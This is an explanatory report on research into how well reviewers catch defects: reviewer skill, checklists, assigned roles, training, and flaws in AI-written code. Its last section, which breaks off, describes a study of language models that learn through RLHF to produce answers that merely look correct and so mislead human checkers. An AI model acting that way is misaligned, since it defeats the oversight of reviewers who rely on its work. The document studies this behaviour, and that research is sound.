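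*Reviewing skill* is the ability to find defects, wherever it comes from. An organisation can measure it by giving several people the same work with known defects, then counting the defects each person finds and the false alarms they raise. Skilled reviewers catch more by definition. But an organisation that hasn't run such a test has to guess who is skilled, usually from people's experience or familiarity with the code, so it matters how well those predict skill.

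### Which reviewers took part at Lucent

Team size made little visible difference in the Lucent experiment. In *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections*, Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) reanalyzed the same 88 inspections to find out what did make a difference. They suspected that differences between reviewers, code authors and pieces of code had hidden the effect of team size.

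The researchers used a Poisson regression, a statistical model suited to counts, to explain how many defects each inspection found. They started with team size, the number of sessions and whether the author made repairs between sessions. They then added who wrote the code, how long it was, which part of the compiler it belonged to and whether it dated from the project's first three months. They also used eleven yes-or-no variables to record which regular reviewers took part. Finally, they removed factors that explained little.

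Author, part of the compiler and date overlapped too much to separate. One programmer, for instance, wrote 17 of the 19 pieces that handled the compiler's symbol table. The researchers kept the part of the compiler because it was the easiest to interpret. Their final model also contained the length of the code and the presence of two reviewers, whom they call B and F. They added the three features of the inspection process back in for comparison:

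| Factor | Variation it accounts for (sum of squares) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the code | 59.6 | below 0.0001 |
| Part of the compiler | 43.8 | 0.03 |
| Whether reviewer F took part | 34.7 | 0.0005 |
| Whether reviewer B took part | 32.6 | 0.0007 |
| Repairs between sessions | 4.0 | 0.22 |
| Team size | 2.7 | 0.61 |
| Number of sessions | 1.1 | 0.51 |
| Unexplained | 192.1 | |

The presence of either reviewer B or reviewer F accounted for more than ten times as much variation as team size. Porter and Votta summarise the results in *What Makes Inspections Work?*, attributing 50% of the variation to the code and the reviewers, and 3% to how the inspections were organised.

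Much of that 50% comes from the length of the code rather than expertise, since longer code usually contains more defects to find. B and F together account for a little under a fifth of the total in the table, and even that is probably too high. The researchers picked them out of eleven people after seeing the results, and people picked for striking results tend to look more exceptional than they are.

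B and F also stood out when the researchers modelled separately what people found while reading alone and what came up in meetings, which is further evidence for a large effect. But in the 15 inspections where two pairs read the same code without repairs in between, the pairs usually found nearly the same number of defects. If one outstanding person made a large difference, we would expect bigger gaps between the pairs.

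Reviewers H and I raised few issues of any kind. J and K raised many, but most of theirs were rejected in the meetings. The six people who were building the compiler raised more issues than the five from other projects, but a very high share of these concerned readability and maintenance, perhaps because the six would have to maintain the code themselves. F was an exception among the six, reporting almost as many true defects as maintenance issues.

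Nobody knows what made F different. The researchers had no measure of experience to put in the model, but all 11 reviewers had similar backgrounds and at least five years at the company, so their CVs would have given a manager little basis for choosing between them.

Porter and colleagues concluded that researchers should stop rearranging the inspection process and look for better ways of detecting defects. The data don't show that better methods would work, because no reviewer at Lucent used a checklist or other prescribed method. Porter and colleagues also suggested choosing reviewers carefully and studying how the best ones read, which the data support more directly.

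Work by Hatton, cited in *What Makes a Code Review Useful to OpenDev Developers?* (Turzo and Bosu, 2023), also suggests that the best reviewers can be up to ten times as efficient as the worst. But comparing the best with the worst exaggerates the usual difference between reviewers. If thirty equally able reviewers find four defects on average, chance alone will probably lead a few to find one or none and another to find eight or more.

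### Years of experience

In 2013, Edmundson and colleagues tested the effect of experience by hiring 30 developers to review a small web application by hand. The application had seven known vulnerabilities of three types. In *cross-site scripting*, an attacker gets a website to run malicious code in another visitor's browser. In *cross-site request forgery*, an attacker makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user never intended. In *SQL injection*, an attacker enters commands for the site's database into an input such as a search box.

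None of the 30 developers found all seven vulnerabilities, and more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate or effective. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) cites Edmundson and colleagues as saying that manual review can be expensive and impractical because several people have to inspect the code to find a vulnerability.

However, a perfect score is hard to get. If each developer had an independent 60% chance of finding each vulnerability, only 2.8% of developers would find all seven, and there would be a 43% chance that nobody in a group of 30 did. The result rules out a group of near-perfect reviewers, but most of the 30 could still have been fairly good.

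The number of reviewers needed to find every vulnerability depends heavily on their skill. If each reviewer has a 60% chance of finding any given vulnerability, five working separately would have a 93% chance of finding all seven between them. If each has a 30% chance, it would take 13 reviewers to do as well. Both calculations assume that the vulnerabilities are equally hard to find, so the number of reviewers needed in practice would probably be higher.

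Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. One likely reason is that people differ in how sure they want to be before they report something. Suppose two developers have the same ten suspicions about an application, and four are correct. One reports only the three they are most sure of, and two of those are real. The other reports all ten, and so finds twice as many vulnerabilities without knowing any more, but also raises six false alarms instead of one.

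An organisation that ranks reviewers only by the defects they find will therefore tend to favour those who report the most. That may suit the organisation if false alarms are easy to check, but it could get some of the same benefit by telling its cautious reviewers to report their doubts.

The result on experience has limits too. A sample of thirty people is large enough to reveal a strong relationship between experience and success but could easily miss a modest one. General programming experience may also be the wrong kind to measure, since someone can build websites for ten years without learning how people attack them.

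### Familiarity with the code

In *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews*, Bosu, Greiler and Bird studied familiarity on a much larger scale, using about 1.5 million review comments from five Microsoft projects. They asked seven developers to rate comments on their own code, then labelled several hundred more comments themselves and trained software to classify the rest as useful or not. The best single sign of a useful comment was that the code's author then changed the line it referred to or one next to it. By this measure, about 65% of comments were useful.

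Among people reviewing a file for the first time, only 32% to 37% of comments were useful, compared with 65% to 71% among people who had reviewed it before. The share continued to rise until about the fifth review of a file, then levelled off between 70% and 80%. Having changed the file also helped in most projects, as did a year at the company:

| Project | Useful comments: never changed the file | Changed it before | New at Microsoft | After the first year |
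|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | 66% | 74% | 60% | 66% |
| Bing | 60% | 71% | 62% | 67% |
| Exchange | 62% | 63% | no steady trend | no steady trend |
| Office | 67% | 72% | 60% | 68% |
| Visual Studio | 66% | 70% | 60% | 70% |

Reviewers improved with time at the company almost entirely during their first year, while they were still learning the projects and tools. After that, they were about as useful as their senior colleagues. This fits the idea that experience helps mainly by making people familiar with the code.

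But a reviewer with a higher share of useful comments doesn't necessarily catch more defects. The Microsoft developers counted remarks about naming and layout as useful, but not questions asked only to understand the code. Suppose a newcomer points out two defects and asks four questions, while a regular reviewer points out one defect, suggests two better names and asks one question. The newcomer found twice as many defects, but only a third of the newcomer's comments count as useful, compared with three quarters of the regular's. Newcomers to a file probably ask more questions, which could account for much of the gap.

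Paul and colleagues' Chromium OS results are better evidence on this point because they concern vulnerabilities that reviewers caught or missed. Reviewers who knew the file did better than those with the most reviews overall. Turzo and Bosu also describe research at Mozilla by Kononenko and colleagues, in which reviewers with more experience on the project missed fewer defects.

Turzo and Bosu themselves, however, found no significant relationship between how useful a reviewer's comments were and how often the reviewer had reviewed the file or how much of its code they had written. They labelled 2,500 review comments from Nova, a large open-source project in the OpenDev community, and scored them by how highly developers rated each type of comment, so a report of a functional defect counted for more than a remark about documentation. Bosu and colleagues had classed both as useful. Reviewers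 who had contributed more code to the project overall wrote more useful comments, but those who had been around longest wrote less useful ones. The project had many casual contributors who had joined years earlier and made few changes since.

These results are weak evidence against the value of familiarity, because all the factors together did little to explain which comments were useful. One result favours familiarity, since reviewers who had written more of a file were more likely to report a functional defect than to start a discussion. But Nova does suggest that an organisation should be wary of using years with a project to measure how well somebody knows it.

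Reviewers can also come from outside the author's team. At Microsoft, about three quarters of review comments came from the author's own team, but those from other teams were just as likely to be useful. Many of the outside reviewers may have already known the files, so this doesn't show that someone new to them would do as well. But an organisation looking for people who know the code can search beyond the team that wrote it.

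### Knowledge of the kind of defect

The clearest evidence that the right knowledge helps comes from outside code review. *Finding Usability Problems Through Heuristic Evaluation* (Nielsen, 1992) reports an experiment in which three groups looked for faults in the same telephone banking system. The 31 novices were computer science students with no training in interface design. The 19 specialists had a graduate degree or several years of work in usability, the study of how easy things are to use. Another 14 specialists had also worked on telephone systems.

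Everyone read a printed exchange of a customer trying to move $1,000 from a savings account to a checking account. The customer enters both account numbers and the amount, confirms the transfer, and only then hears, "You do not have access to use this function". Nielsen counted 16 usability problems in the exchange. The middle columns below show the average share of these problems that one person found, with the five on which telephone specialists had the largest advantage over ordinary specialists shown separately.

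| Evaluators | Five telephone problems | Other eleven problems | All 16 | People needed to find about three quarters or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 12% | 26% | 22% | 14 |
| Usability specialists | 32% | 45% | 41% | 3 |
| Specialists who also knew telephone systems | 73% | 54% | 60% | 2 |

The telephone specialists were only slightly better than the other specialists on the eleven remaining problems. Their advantage came mostly from faults that matter much more when customers hear a menu than when they read it. For example, the menu announced "Enter one for account information", which makes callers remember a number before they know whether they want the option. On a screen, this order would be harmless or even preferable. Only 3% of novices and 11% of the other specialists objected to it, compared with 71% of telephone specialists.

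The telephone specialists knew how such systems tend to go wrong. This defect knowledge is narrower than familiarity with a product, and Nielsen didn't test whether knowing this bank's system would have helped further.

Novices could make up for their lack of knowledge with numbers, but the number needed rose steeply with the share of problems to be found. If the formula for nominal teams is applied to each problem separately, three novices would find about 40% of the problems, as many as one ordinary specialist. Three of those specialists found 74%, but Nielsen needed 14 novices to pass 75%. Fourteen novices would have found 97% if the problems had all been equally hard, but they kept finding the same easy ones, like the generalists in the earlier example. Two telephone specialists, who found 81% between them, would be better value than 14 novices even if each specialist were paid six times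 as much as a novice.

Adding more novices of the same kind might never have exposed one of the problems, which was that the system used both "press" and "enter" for the same action. None of the 31 novices mentioned it, while 32% of ordinary specialists and 57% of telephone specialists did. That problem was minor, though, and more than half of the novices found each of the three problems that Nielsen considered catastrophic, so a small group of novices would probably have caught all three.

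Even the best experts benefited from other reviewers' findings. Nielsen, already an authority on the method, first listed only ten of the 16 problems and added the other six after reading what the participants wrote. Everyone had trouble noticing that customers were not told how to solve the access problem. Only 21% of telephone specialists caught it.

The experiment may overstate the value of expertise. The list contained only problems that somebody had found, and specialists' ideas about good design helped determine what counted as a problem. Nielsen had no test that could settle whether a reviewer was right, as a failed transfer or a stolen password can in software. The figures also leave out false alarms. Still, greater diligence or willingness to complain would not easily explain, alone, the telephone specialists' large lead on five particular problems.

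### Does expertise matter more than teamwork?

*The effectiveness of software development technical reviews* (Sauer, Jeffery and colleagues, 2000) applies a theory of group behaviour to software reviews and argues that a review's performance depends mainly on people's expertise at the task. On this view, organisations should learn what makes someone good at reading software and rethink how they manage reviews. The paper explains earlier findings and proposes research to test its claims.

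If the theory is right, a group that meets should find about as much as its members would have found separately. *Software group reviews and the impact of procedural roles*, a thesis on two experiments with programs in the business language COBOL, supports this. Groups found more true defects than the average individual, but no more than nominal groups, whose members work separately and have their findings combined. Meeting did help groups filter out false alarms that individuals had raised. But the meetings that Halling and Biffl studied tended to drop defects that only one person had noticed, and a specialist's most valuable finds are likely to be of this kind.

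The theory also accounts poorly for teams whose members miss the same things. In the railway signalling experiment, choosing people by their individual scores would have produced a team of two checkers, but a checker and a tester together missed fewer faults. Similarly, Nielsen's results suggest that after two telephone specialists have reviewed the banking system, a third will mostly repeat their findings, while somebody who knows banking law might add more.

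*An Extension of the Behavioural Theory of Group Performance* (2003) objects that the original theory did not consider how the inspection process or the work being inspected affects the model. The Lucent data support part of this objection, since code length and the part of the compiler each accounted for more variation than either of the two notable reviewers. This is consistent with the claim that expertise matters more than process, because a manager usually can't choose how many defects the code contains. But it makes reviewers who worked on different code hard to compare.

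Whether experts catch more depends on what expertise means. Years of experience was a poor predictor of how well Edmundson and colleagues' developers did, and time at Microsoft stopped helping after the first year. Knowledge of defects was a very good predictor in Nielsen's experiment, but mainly for the defects it concerned, so the best expert for one piece of work may be an ordinary reviewer of the next. If expertise means skill at reviewing, it is nearly true by definition that experts catch more, though this could still be useful if organisations can identify skilled people in advance.

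A test with planted defects is the most direct way to compare reviewers, but a short test is unreliable. Suppose one reviewer has a 50% chance of finding each defect and another has a 30% chance, independently for each defect. The weaker reviewer will match or beat the stronger one about 24% of the time on a test with ten defects, and about 4% of the time on a test with 40. At Lucent, a typical piece of code yielded three or four true defects, so a manager would have had to watch someone through about a dozen inspections to learn as much as from the 40-defect test.

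## Can training, checklists or assigned roles make reviewers better?

An organisation that can't tell which of its reviewers are best can still try to improve all of them. The easiest way is to tell them what to look for. A programmer who overlooks the negative amount in the bank-transfer function may know that negative amounts are dangerous but not be thinking about attackers while reading the code.

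### Telling reviewers to look for vulnerabilities

*Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) tested this on 146 people, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional experience. Each reviewed a change to a program that manages employees' holidays. The instructions didn't mention security.

The researchers randomly gave each participant one of two versions. One built a database query directly from the user's text, which allows SQL injection. The other let employees buy extra days of holiday without checking that the number was positive, so someone who entered −5 days would receive money instead of paying. This is the same mistake as in the transfer function. SQL injection is a textbook attack with a recognisable pattern, but reviewers have to think of the holiday attack themselves.

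After the first review, the researchers told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited those who had missed it to look again.

| | SQL injection | Negative number of days |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 80 | 66 |
| Found it in the first review | 52 (65%) | 14 (21%) |
| Found it only after the warning | 13 (16%) | 7 (11%) |
| Never found it | 15 (19%) | 45 (68%) |

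Participants found the SQL injection about three times as often in the first review. (The paper's "seven times more likely" is an odds ratio.) Carelessness doesn't explain the difference, because both versions also contained an ordinary bug, and the people who reviewed the negative-number version found it slightly more often.

Of the 80 people who had missed their vulnerability, 20 found it after the warning. The experiment had no group that looked again without a warning, so some of them might have found it on a second reading anyway. But nobody found the ordinary bug on the second reading, which suggests that rereading alone achieved little.

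The warning mainly helped people who already had the relevant knowledge. Of those who had missed the SQL injection, 46% found it once they knew there was something to find, compared with 13% of those who had missed the negative number. Several people in the second group mistook the ordinary bug for the vulnerability.

A second reviewer might have helped slightly more than a warning and a second look. If reviewers missed each vulnerability independently, at least one of two people without a warning would find the SQL injection 88% of the time and the negative number 38% of the time. One person with a warning and a second look found them 81% and 32% of the time. The second look probably takes less time than a second person's review, though, because the first person already understands the code.

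An organisation can ask its reviewers to look for a vulnerability, though it can't honestly tell them that every change contains one. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, tried such a request with 150 people, who reviewed 160 lines of code for registering users on a website. The code had two vulnerabilities: it copied users' private details into a log file when a database error occurred, and it protected passwords with MD5, an old method of scrambling data that attackers can now break.

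One group received no instructions about security. The researchers told the other three that they were interested in security problems, and explained what a vulnerability is. Two of these three groups also had to work through a checklist. One group's checklist had 22 questions, and the other's had seven chosen to fit the code. Both checklists covered the two vulnerabilities.

| Group | People | Found the log-file problem | Found the MD5 problem |
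|---|---|---|---|
| No security instruction | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Security instruction | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Instruction and 22-question checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Instruction and 7-question checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

By the formula for nominal teams, it would take four reviewers without the instruction to match one who had it on the MD5 problem, and 21 on the log-file problem. The figure of 21 is very uncertain because only one person without the instruction found that problem, and the true number could be as low as four. Even so, the short instruction helped as much as several extra reviewers would have, and it took almost no effort to give.

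The instruction may have drawbacks that the experiment could not reveal. The code had no other known defects, so the results can't show whether reviewers miss more ordinary bugs when they concentrate on security. The paper also doesn't report false alarms, which probably increase when reviewers expect to find a vulnerability. Each participant did only one review, but someone who reads the same reminder above every pull request may soon stop noticing it.

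### Do checklists help?

Neither checklist produced a clear improvement over the instruction alone. The largest difference was on the MD5 problem, which was found by 68% of people with the short checklist and 61% of those without one. With groups of this size, the true effect could range from a loss of about 13 percentage points to a gain of about 28, so the experiment could easily have missed a useful benefit.

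Participants' explanations suggest that a checklist might not help reviewers who don't know enough to answer its questions, such as whether a method is secure. Most of those who missed the MD5 problem despite having a checklist said they lacked the necessary knowledge. One had considered the method during the review and judged it a good choice.

Hatton (2008), in *Testing the value of checklists in code inspections*, examined 308 inspections by industrial engineers over three years and found no evidence that checklists significantly improved them. Individual engineers found about 53% of the faults on average. Combining two such engineers' findings would raise this to 78% at most, so there is more reason to expect an improvement from a second inspector than from a checklist.

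Other experiments have had mixed results. Braz and colleagues cite one in which students with a checklist found more defects and raised half as many false alarms as students who read without guidance, but they also cite three in which there was no significant difference.

Checklists may work better when the reviewer can answer each question by looking at the page. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* describes a test of an online tool based on CONSORT, a standard list of what a report of a randomised trial should contain. Early-career researchers who had trained with the tool were better at detecting inadequate reporting than the journals' usual review process. A reviewer can fairly easily check whether a report says how patients were assigned to treatments, but checking whether a program handles every possible input correctly is much harder,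 even with a list of questions. The difference also can't be attributed to the tool alone, because its users had been trained and had a narrower task than an ordinary journal reviewer.

### Giving each reviewer a role

In *perspective-based reading*, each reviewer reads the work from the viewpoint of someone who will depend on it, such as a tester, a maintainer or a user, and follows a set of steps suited to that role. *An Internally Replicated Quasi-experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading of Code* (Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich, 1999) tested the method against a checklist in three studies at Bosch Telecom, a German maker of telecommunications equipment, with a total of 60 professional developers.

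Each developer read two pieces of the company's code, between 375 and 915 lines long, in which an experienced colleague had planted typical defects. For one piece, developers used a one-page checklist of 27 questions, such as whether the program declares every variable before using it. For the other, they took one of two roles, and both roles began with drawing a diagram of the calls between functions.

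The *code analyst* then started with the simplest functions, wrote down what each one did, and compared this with the specification. An analyst reading the transfer function would write that it charges for transfers of 500 or more, and see that under the bank's rules the charge applies only to transfers of more than 500. The *tester* chose inputs to run every branch and loop, worked out by hand what the code would do with them, and compared the results with the specification. A tester who thought to try a transfer of −100 would find that the sender's balance goes up.

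Half of the developers used the checklist first and half took a role first. The researchers then combined the individual findings of two people, either two checklist readers or an analyst and a tester. Pairs found between 58% and 78% of the defects on average, and did better with roles in all three studies:

| Study | Additional share of defects found with roles | Change in reading time per person | Time saved per defect found, including meetings |
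|---|---|---|---|
| First | about 13 percentage points | 30 minutes more | about 18 minutes |
| Second | about 9 percentage points | 14 minutes more | about 24 minutes |
| Third | about 15 percentage points | 18 minutes less | about 7 minutes |

Extra effort could explain some of the improvement in the first study, where people took about a quarter longer with a role than with the checklist. It can't explain the improvement in the third, where people spent less time with a role and improved the most. The second study's result alone could fairly easily be due to chance, but the three together are good evidence that roles worked better than the checklist at Bosch.

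No group read the code in its usual way, so the studies don't directly show how much better roles are than no method. If Hatton is right that checklists make little difference, the gain over unaided reading would be about the same as the gain over checklists. But Laitenberger had helped to develop perspective-based reading, and the results may be less impressive when someone with no stake in the method introduces it. Developers might also give it up, because when the researchers asked which way of reading was easiest, 34 of the 60 chose the checklist and only 11 chose the roles.

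Other experiments have been less favourable. *Assessing defect detection performance of interacting teams in object-oriented design inspection* (2004) reports that 54 undergraduates who inspected software designs did not do significantly better with perspective-based reading than with a checklist. Students may find it hard to read like a tester if they have never worked as one, and the sample may have been too small to show a moderate benefit. Laitenberger and colleagues also cite five experiments on a related method, in which each person reading a requirements document looks for one class of defect. Two of the five, both with students, found no advantage. The combined result favoured the method, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

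### Why different roles can help

Roles should reduce correlated misses, because each reviewer concentrates on things that the other may skim over. But a reviewer with a role may also find fewer defects outside it. Laitenberger and colleagues worked out when the exchange is worthwhile. Suppose that half of a document's defects fall within each of two roles, and that a checklist reader has a 50% chance of finding any defect:

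| Pair | Chance of finding a defect in one's own role | Chance of finding any other defect | At least one finds it | Both find it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two checklist readers | no roles | 50% | 75% | 25% |
| Strong focus | 80% | 12% | 82% | 10% |
| Weak focus | 60% | 10% | 64% | 6% |
| Strong focus, still alert to other defects | 80% | 46% | 89% | 37% |

In the second row, the pair misses a defect only if both the person assigned to it (20%) and the other person (88%) miss it. That happens 17.6% of the time, so they find 82.4%. Each member alone finds 46% of defects, compared with 50% for a checklist reader, but the pair does better than two checklist readers because its members tend to miss different defects. In the third row, the roles take more attention away from other defects than they add to the assigned ones, and the pair would have done better with checklists. If a role leaves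 someone with only a 12% chance of finding other defects, it has to raise their chance of finding assigned defects to about 72% for the pair to match one using checklists.

A manager who wants to know whether roles are working should count the defects that both reviewers miss, which requires work with known defects. Supporters of assigned roles often argued that roles work by reducing overlap, meaning the number of defects that both reviewers find. But two reviewers who find nothing also have no overlap, and in the table the pair with the least overlap performs worst while the pair with the most performs best.

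The Bosch studies don't show how much of the gain came from having two different roles. Drawing diagrams and writing test cases also makes people work through the code instead of just looking at it, so two testers might have done as well as a tester and an analyst. The railway signalling experiment, in which the mixed pair did best, is better evidence for mixing.

The benefit of mixing reading methods also depends on the number of reviewers. Biffl and Gutjahr used experimental data to calculate the best combination for each team size. Above a certain size, a mixture found more defects than any single method and had a higher benefit after subtracting the cost of people's time.

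An organisation could use a simple version of this by asking only one of two reviewers to look for vulnerabilities. That reviewer should get most of the benefit that Braz and colleagues found, and the other would still look for ordinary bugs.

### Does training work?

Instructions and roles help people use what they already know, while training is supposed to give them new knowledge. Medical journals have tested training in randomised trials. *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a trial with 607 reviewers at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. The researchers randomly assigned them to a face-to-face course, a self-teaching package, or no training. Over the course of the study, each reviewer received the same three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors of method that the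 researchers had inserted.

Reviewers missed most of the nine major errors. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, 418 to 522 people reviewed each paper, and they found an average of 2.6 to about 3 of these errors.

ASAPbio, a non-profit that promotes openness in scientific publishing, reports in its summary of the trial that both trained groups found significantly more major errors than the untrained group. Six months later, the benefit was no longer apparent.

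Trained reviewers spent no more time on their reviews but were more likely to recommend rejection, which was presumably right for papers with nine major errors. Because every test paper was badly flawed, the trial can't show whether training also made reviewers more likely to reject good papers. Some of the improvement may have come from reviewers being more willing to object.

Adding a reviewer instead looks fairly good here. If one person finds three of the nine errors on average, two similar people working separately would find at most five between them, and probably fewer. But the gain would not disappear after six months.

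*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined the results of four randomised trials of training, including the one at the *BMJ*, with 616 reviewers in total. It counted feedback from editors and mentoring as training, along with courses and self-teaching. The mentoring trial, *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?* (Houry, Green and Callaham, 2012), randomly assigned some new reviewers at an emergency medicine journal to discuss each of their first three reviews with an experienced colleague. The researchers hoped this would work better than the brief, general training that earlier trials had tested.

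The combined analysis found no effect of training on the quality of reviews, though the estimate was imprecise and the results varied a lot between trials. But it measured the quality of the whole review rather than the number of errors caught. At the *BMJ*, the self-taught group found more major errors, yet the quality of its reviews improved too little to matter to an editor. So the analysis is only weak evidence that training doesn't help people find errors.

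The *BMJ* result may mean that one session isn't enough. *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* suggests repeated sessions or a longer course, which is plausible but would cost more. Giving reviewers an instruction at the start of each review avoids forgetting, but a reviewer won't learn from it that MD5 is insecure. A specific fact like that might be easier to remember than general advice on judging research methods. If so, security training may help code reviewers more than these trials suggest.

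### Why developers' own opinions are weaker evidence

Many developers believe they need more training. For *Software Security during Modern Code Review*, Braz and Bacchelli interviewed ten developers and surveyed 182 people who review code. Forty-four respondents mentioned a lack of security knowledge and training, more than mentioned any other difficulty. Only 70 said their company or project provided security training.

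These answers don't show that training would help. Reviewers who miss a vulnerability usually never find out, so they can't easily explain why they missed it. Answers also depend heavily on the question. When asked what kinds of problem they focused on during reviews, only nine respondents mentioned security. After vulnerabilities came up in the survey, 111 said they always considered security. The first answer is probably closer to what reviewers do, since few people in the 2022 experiment found the vulnerabilities without being told to look for them.

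People can also be wrong about what has helped them. In that experiment, 32 of the 76 people with a checklist considered it useful, although the groups with checklists did not clearly find more than the group without one. *Why training and specialization is needed for peer review* cites a survey in which 68% of journal reviewers thought formal training would help, but notes that training and mentoring schemes have shown little impact.

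Comparing trained and untrained people is only slightly better. In the 2021 experiment, participants who had taken security courses were more likely to find the SQL injection. But courses made no significant difference in a statistical model that covered both vulnerabilities and controlled for other factors, such as how often participants reviewed code and whether they thought about vulnerabilities when writing it. People who choose to take a security course probably already cared about security. A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning training by chance.

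The survey can still help decide what kind of training to test. Developers complained that they lack knowledge, which is consistent with the case of the reviewer who considered MD5 and thought it was a good choice. A trial could test whether teaching facts such as that MD5 is insecure helps people catch more vulnerabilities months later.

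## How well do people catch errors in AI-generated work?

Nearly all the reviewers described so far checked work written by people. Their results apply to AI-generated work only if AI systems make similar errors and reviewers notice them about as often, and there are reasons to doubt both conditions.

### What is wrong with AI-written code

The largest comparisons come from one research group. Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, took 507,044 functions in Python and Java from public projects and compared each with versions that three AI models had written from the same description. Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, added 280,518 functions in C. Both studies counted flaws with static analysis tools. The table gives the share of functions in which the tools found at least one problem:

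| | Human | OpenAI | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, any flaw | 55% | 39% | 61% | 62% |
| Java, any flaw | 34% | 35% | 70% | 27% |
| C, any flaw | 46% | 42% | 49% | 46% |
| Python, security problem | 5.6% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| Java, security problem | 3.0% | 8.2% | 19.6% | 6.1% |
| C, security problem | 8.9% | 9.4% | 9.1% | 6.7% |

The models differ from each other at least as much as they differ from people. Qwen's model did worst of all in Python and best in Java. The AI-written functions were also about half as long as the human ones, so there was less code in which to find flaws.

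Many of these flaws are not defects in the sense used here. Almost half of the findings in human-written Python came from one rule against using parts of a program that its author has marked as internal. Experienced programmers often break this rule on purpose. The most common flaw in AI-written Python was a parameter that the function accepts but never uses. This can be harmless or serious. If the bank-transfer function ignored its `receiver`, the money would leave one account and never arrive in the other.

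The human and AI code differed more clearly in the kinds of vulnerability than in the totals. In Python, the tools found 2,243 cases of *command injection* in the human code and 13,419 in the OpenAI model's code. In this kind of attack, someone hides instructions to the computer in an ordinary input. In C, the tools found 29,164 buffer overflows in the human code, compared with 14,231 to 22,454 for the models. A buffer overflow occurs when a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. The models wrote more race conditions.

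It is hard to say whether this mix is easier or harder for reviewers to catch. Chromium OS reviewers caught most of the race conditions in Paul and colleagues' data, and command injection resembles the SQL injection that 65% of Braz and colleagues' participants noticed unprompted. Both kinds of error follow recognisable patterns, but static analysis tools can count only errors that do. The studies that used these tools therefore don't show whether AI models are more or less likely than people to make other errors, such as failing to check for a negative transfer amount.

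The models in the table are also old. The OpenAI model used for Python and Java dates from April 2023. Improta and colleagues therefore ran a newer one, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 from May 2026, on 600 tasks chosen because the older models had done badly on them:

| | Any flaw, human | Any flaw, Claude | Security problem, human | Security problem, Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 62.0% | 63.0% | 15.5% | 28.0% |
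| Java | 57.5% | 64.5% | 12.5% | 16.0% |
| C | 72.0% | 68.5% | 40.0% | 46.5% |

Claude's functions were nearly as long as the human ones in Python and Java, and about four fifths as long in C. Claude's code had 933 flaws in total and the human code had 947, and Claude's no longer showed the older models' excess of boilerplate errors. Security problems were still more common in Claude's code overall (30.2% of tasks, compared with 22.7% for people), though the difference was clear only in Python. Claude wrote each function in one attempt from a short description. A coding agent that can run its code and fix failures might do better, and Anthropic has since released stronger models.

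Reviewers who have learned what AI errors look like will therefore have to keep learning, though some of what they know seems to stay useful. On 63% of the 600 tasks, Claude made at least one error of the same class as the earlier models had made, but the classes are broad enough that some of these matches may be coincidence.

Improta and colleagues advise reviewers of AI-written code to worry less about complexity and to look for missing input checks, unhandled special cases, ignored error codes, passwords written into the program and leftover debugging output. After adjusting for length, they did not find many more flaws in complicated functions than in simple ones. The advice is sensible, but they based it on what the tools found and did not test whether reviewers who follow it catch more flaws.

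### Tidy work and rare errors

Careless people often produce work that looks careless, which helps reviewers decide where to look. Suppose 10 of 100 code changes contain a defect. Six of those 10 look sloppy, with confusing names or stray comments, and so do 18 of the 90 sound ones. A reviewer short of time could read only the 24 sloppy changes closely and still cover six of the 10 defective ones. If an AI system had written all 100 in the same tidy style, with the same number of defects, the reviewer would have to pick 24 at random and would cover only 2.4 defective changes on average.

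A little evidence suggests that cues learned from human code can mislead reviewers of AI code. Improta and colleagues scored how predictable the structure of each function was, given the rest of its author's code. Among human-written functions of similar length, the less predictable ones had slightly more flaws. In Python, two of the three AI models showed the reverse, because their most predictable functions were boilerplate that repeated the same flaw. These correlations were weak (0.06 for people, −0.18 and −0.14 for the two models), so relying on this cue would do a reviewer little harm with either human or AI code.

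A second worry is that AI-generated work will become good enough for reviewers to stop expecting errors. If 5% of changes contain a defect and a reviewer catches 60% of those, two defects get through for every 100 changes. If a better model reduces the share to 1%, at most one can get through, even if the reviewer catches nothing. So rarer errors can't by themselves leave an organisation worse off.

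Review is poorer value when a better model makes fewer errors. The reviewer used to find a defect every 33 changes and now finds one every 167, or one every 333 if boredom halves the detection probability to 30%. A second reviewer who is equally bored costs as much as before and finds very little. The organisation can also lose the benefit of the better model by using it to produce more. If it produces 300 changes instead of 100, with a defect in 1% of them, a reviewer who finds 30% of the defects again lets about two through.

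The 60% and 30% here are only illustrations. How much alertness falls when people review good AI output has to be measured, and experiments in which errors are common can't measure it. This limitation applies to the two studies of AI-written text discussed below, where reviewers marked at least one error in 71% of the texts in one study and 42% in the other.

### Training a model on human approval

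The third difference is more worrying, because it could make errors harder for even an alert reviewer to see. Developers often train language models by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developers adjust the first model so that its answers earn high predicted ratings. If raters can't tell a correct answer from one that only looks correct, the training will reward both.

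Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how well people catch a model's errors on two tasks. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and argued for its choice. The 35 reviewers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the second, a model wrote a program to solve a difficult puzzle, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write their own tests.

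The researchers had people review each model's answers from before and after RLHF, without telling them which were which. For the questions, they tried two sources of ratings, one made for this kind of task and one from a public website where users compare chatbots.

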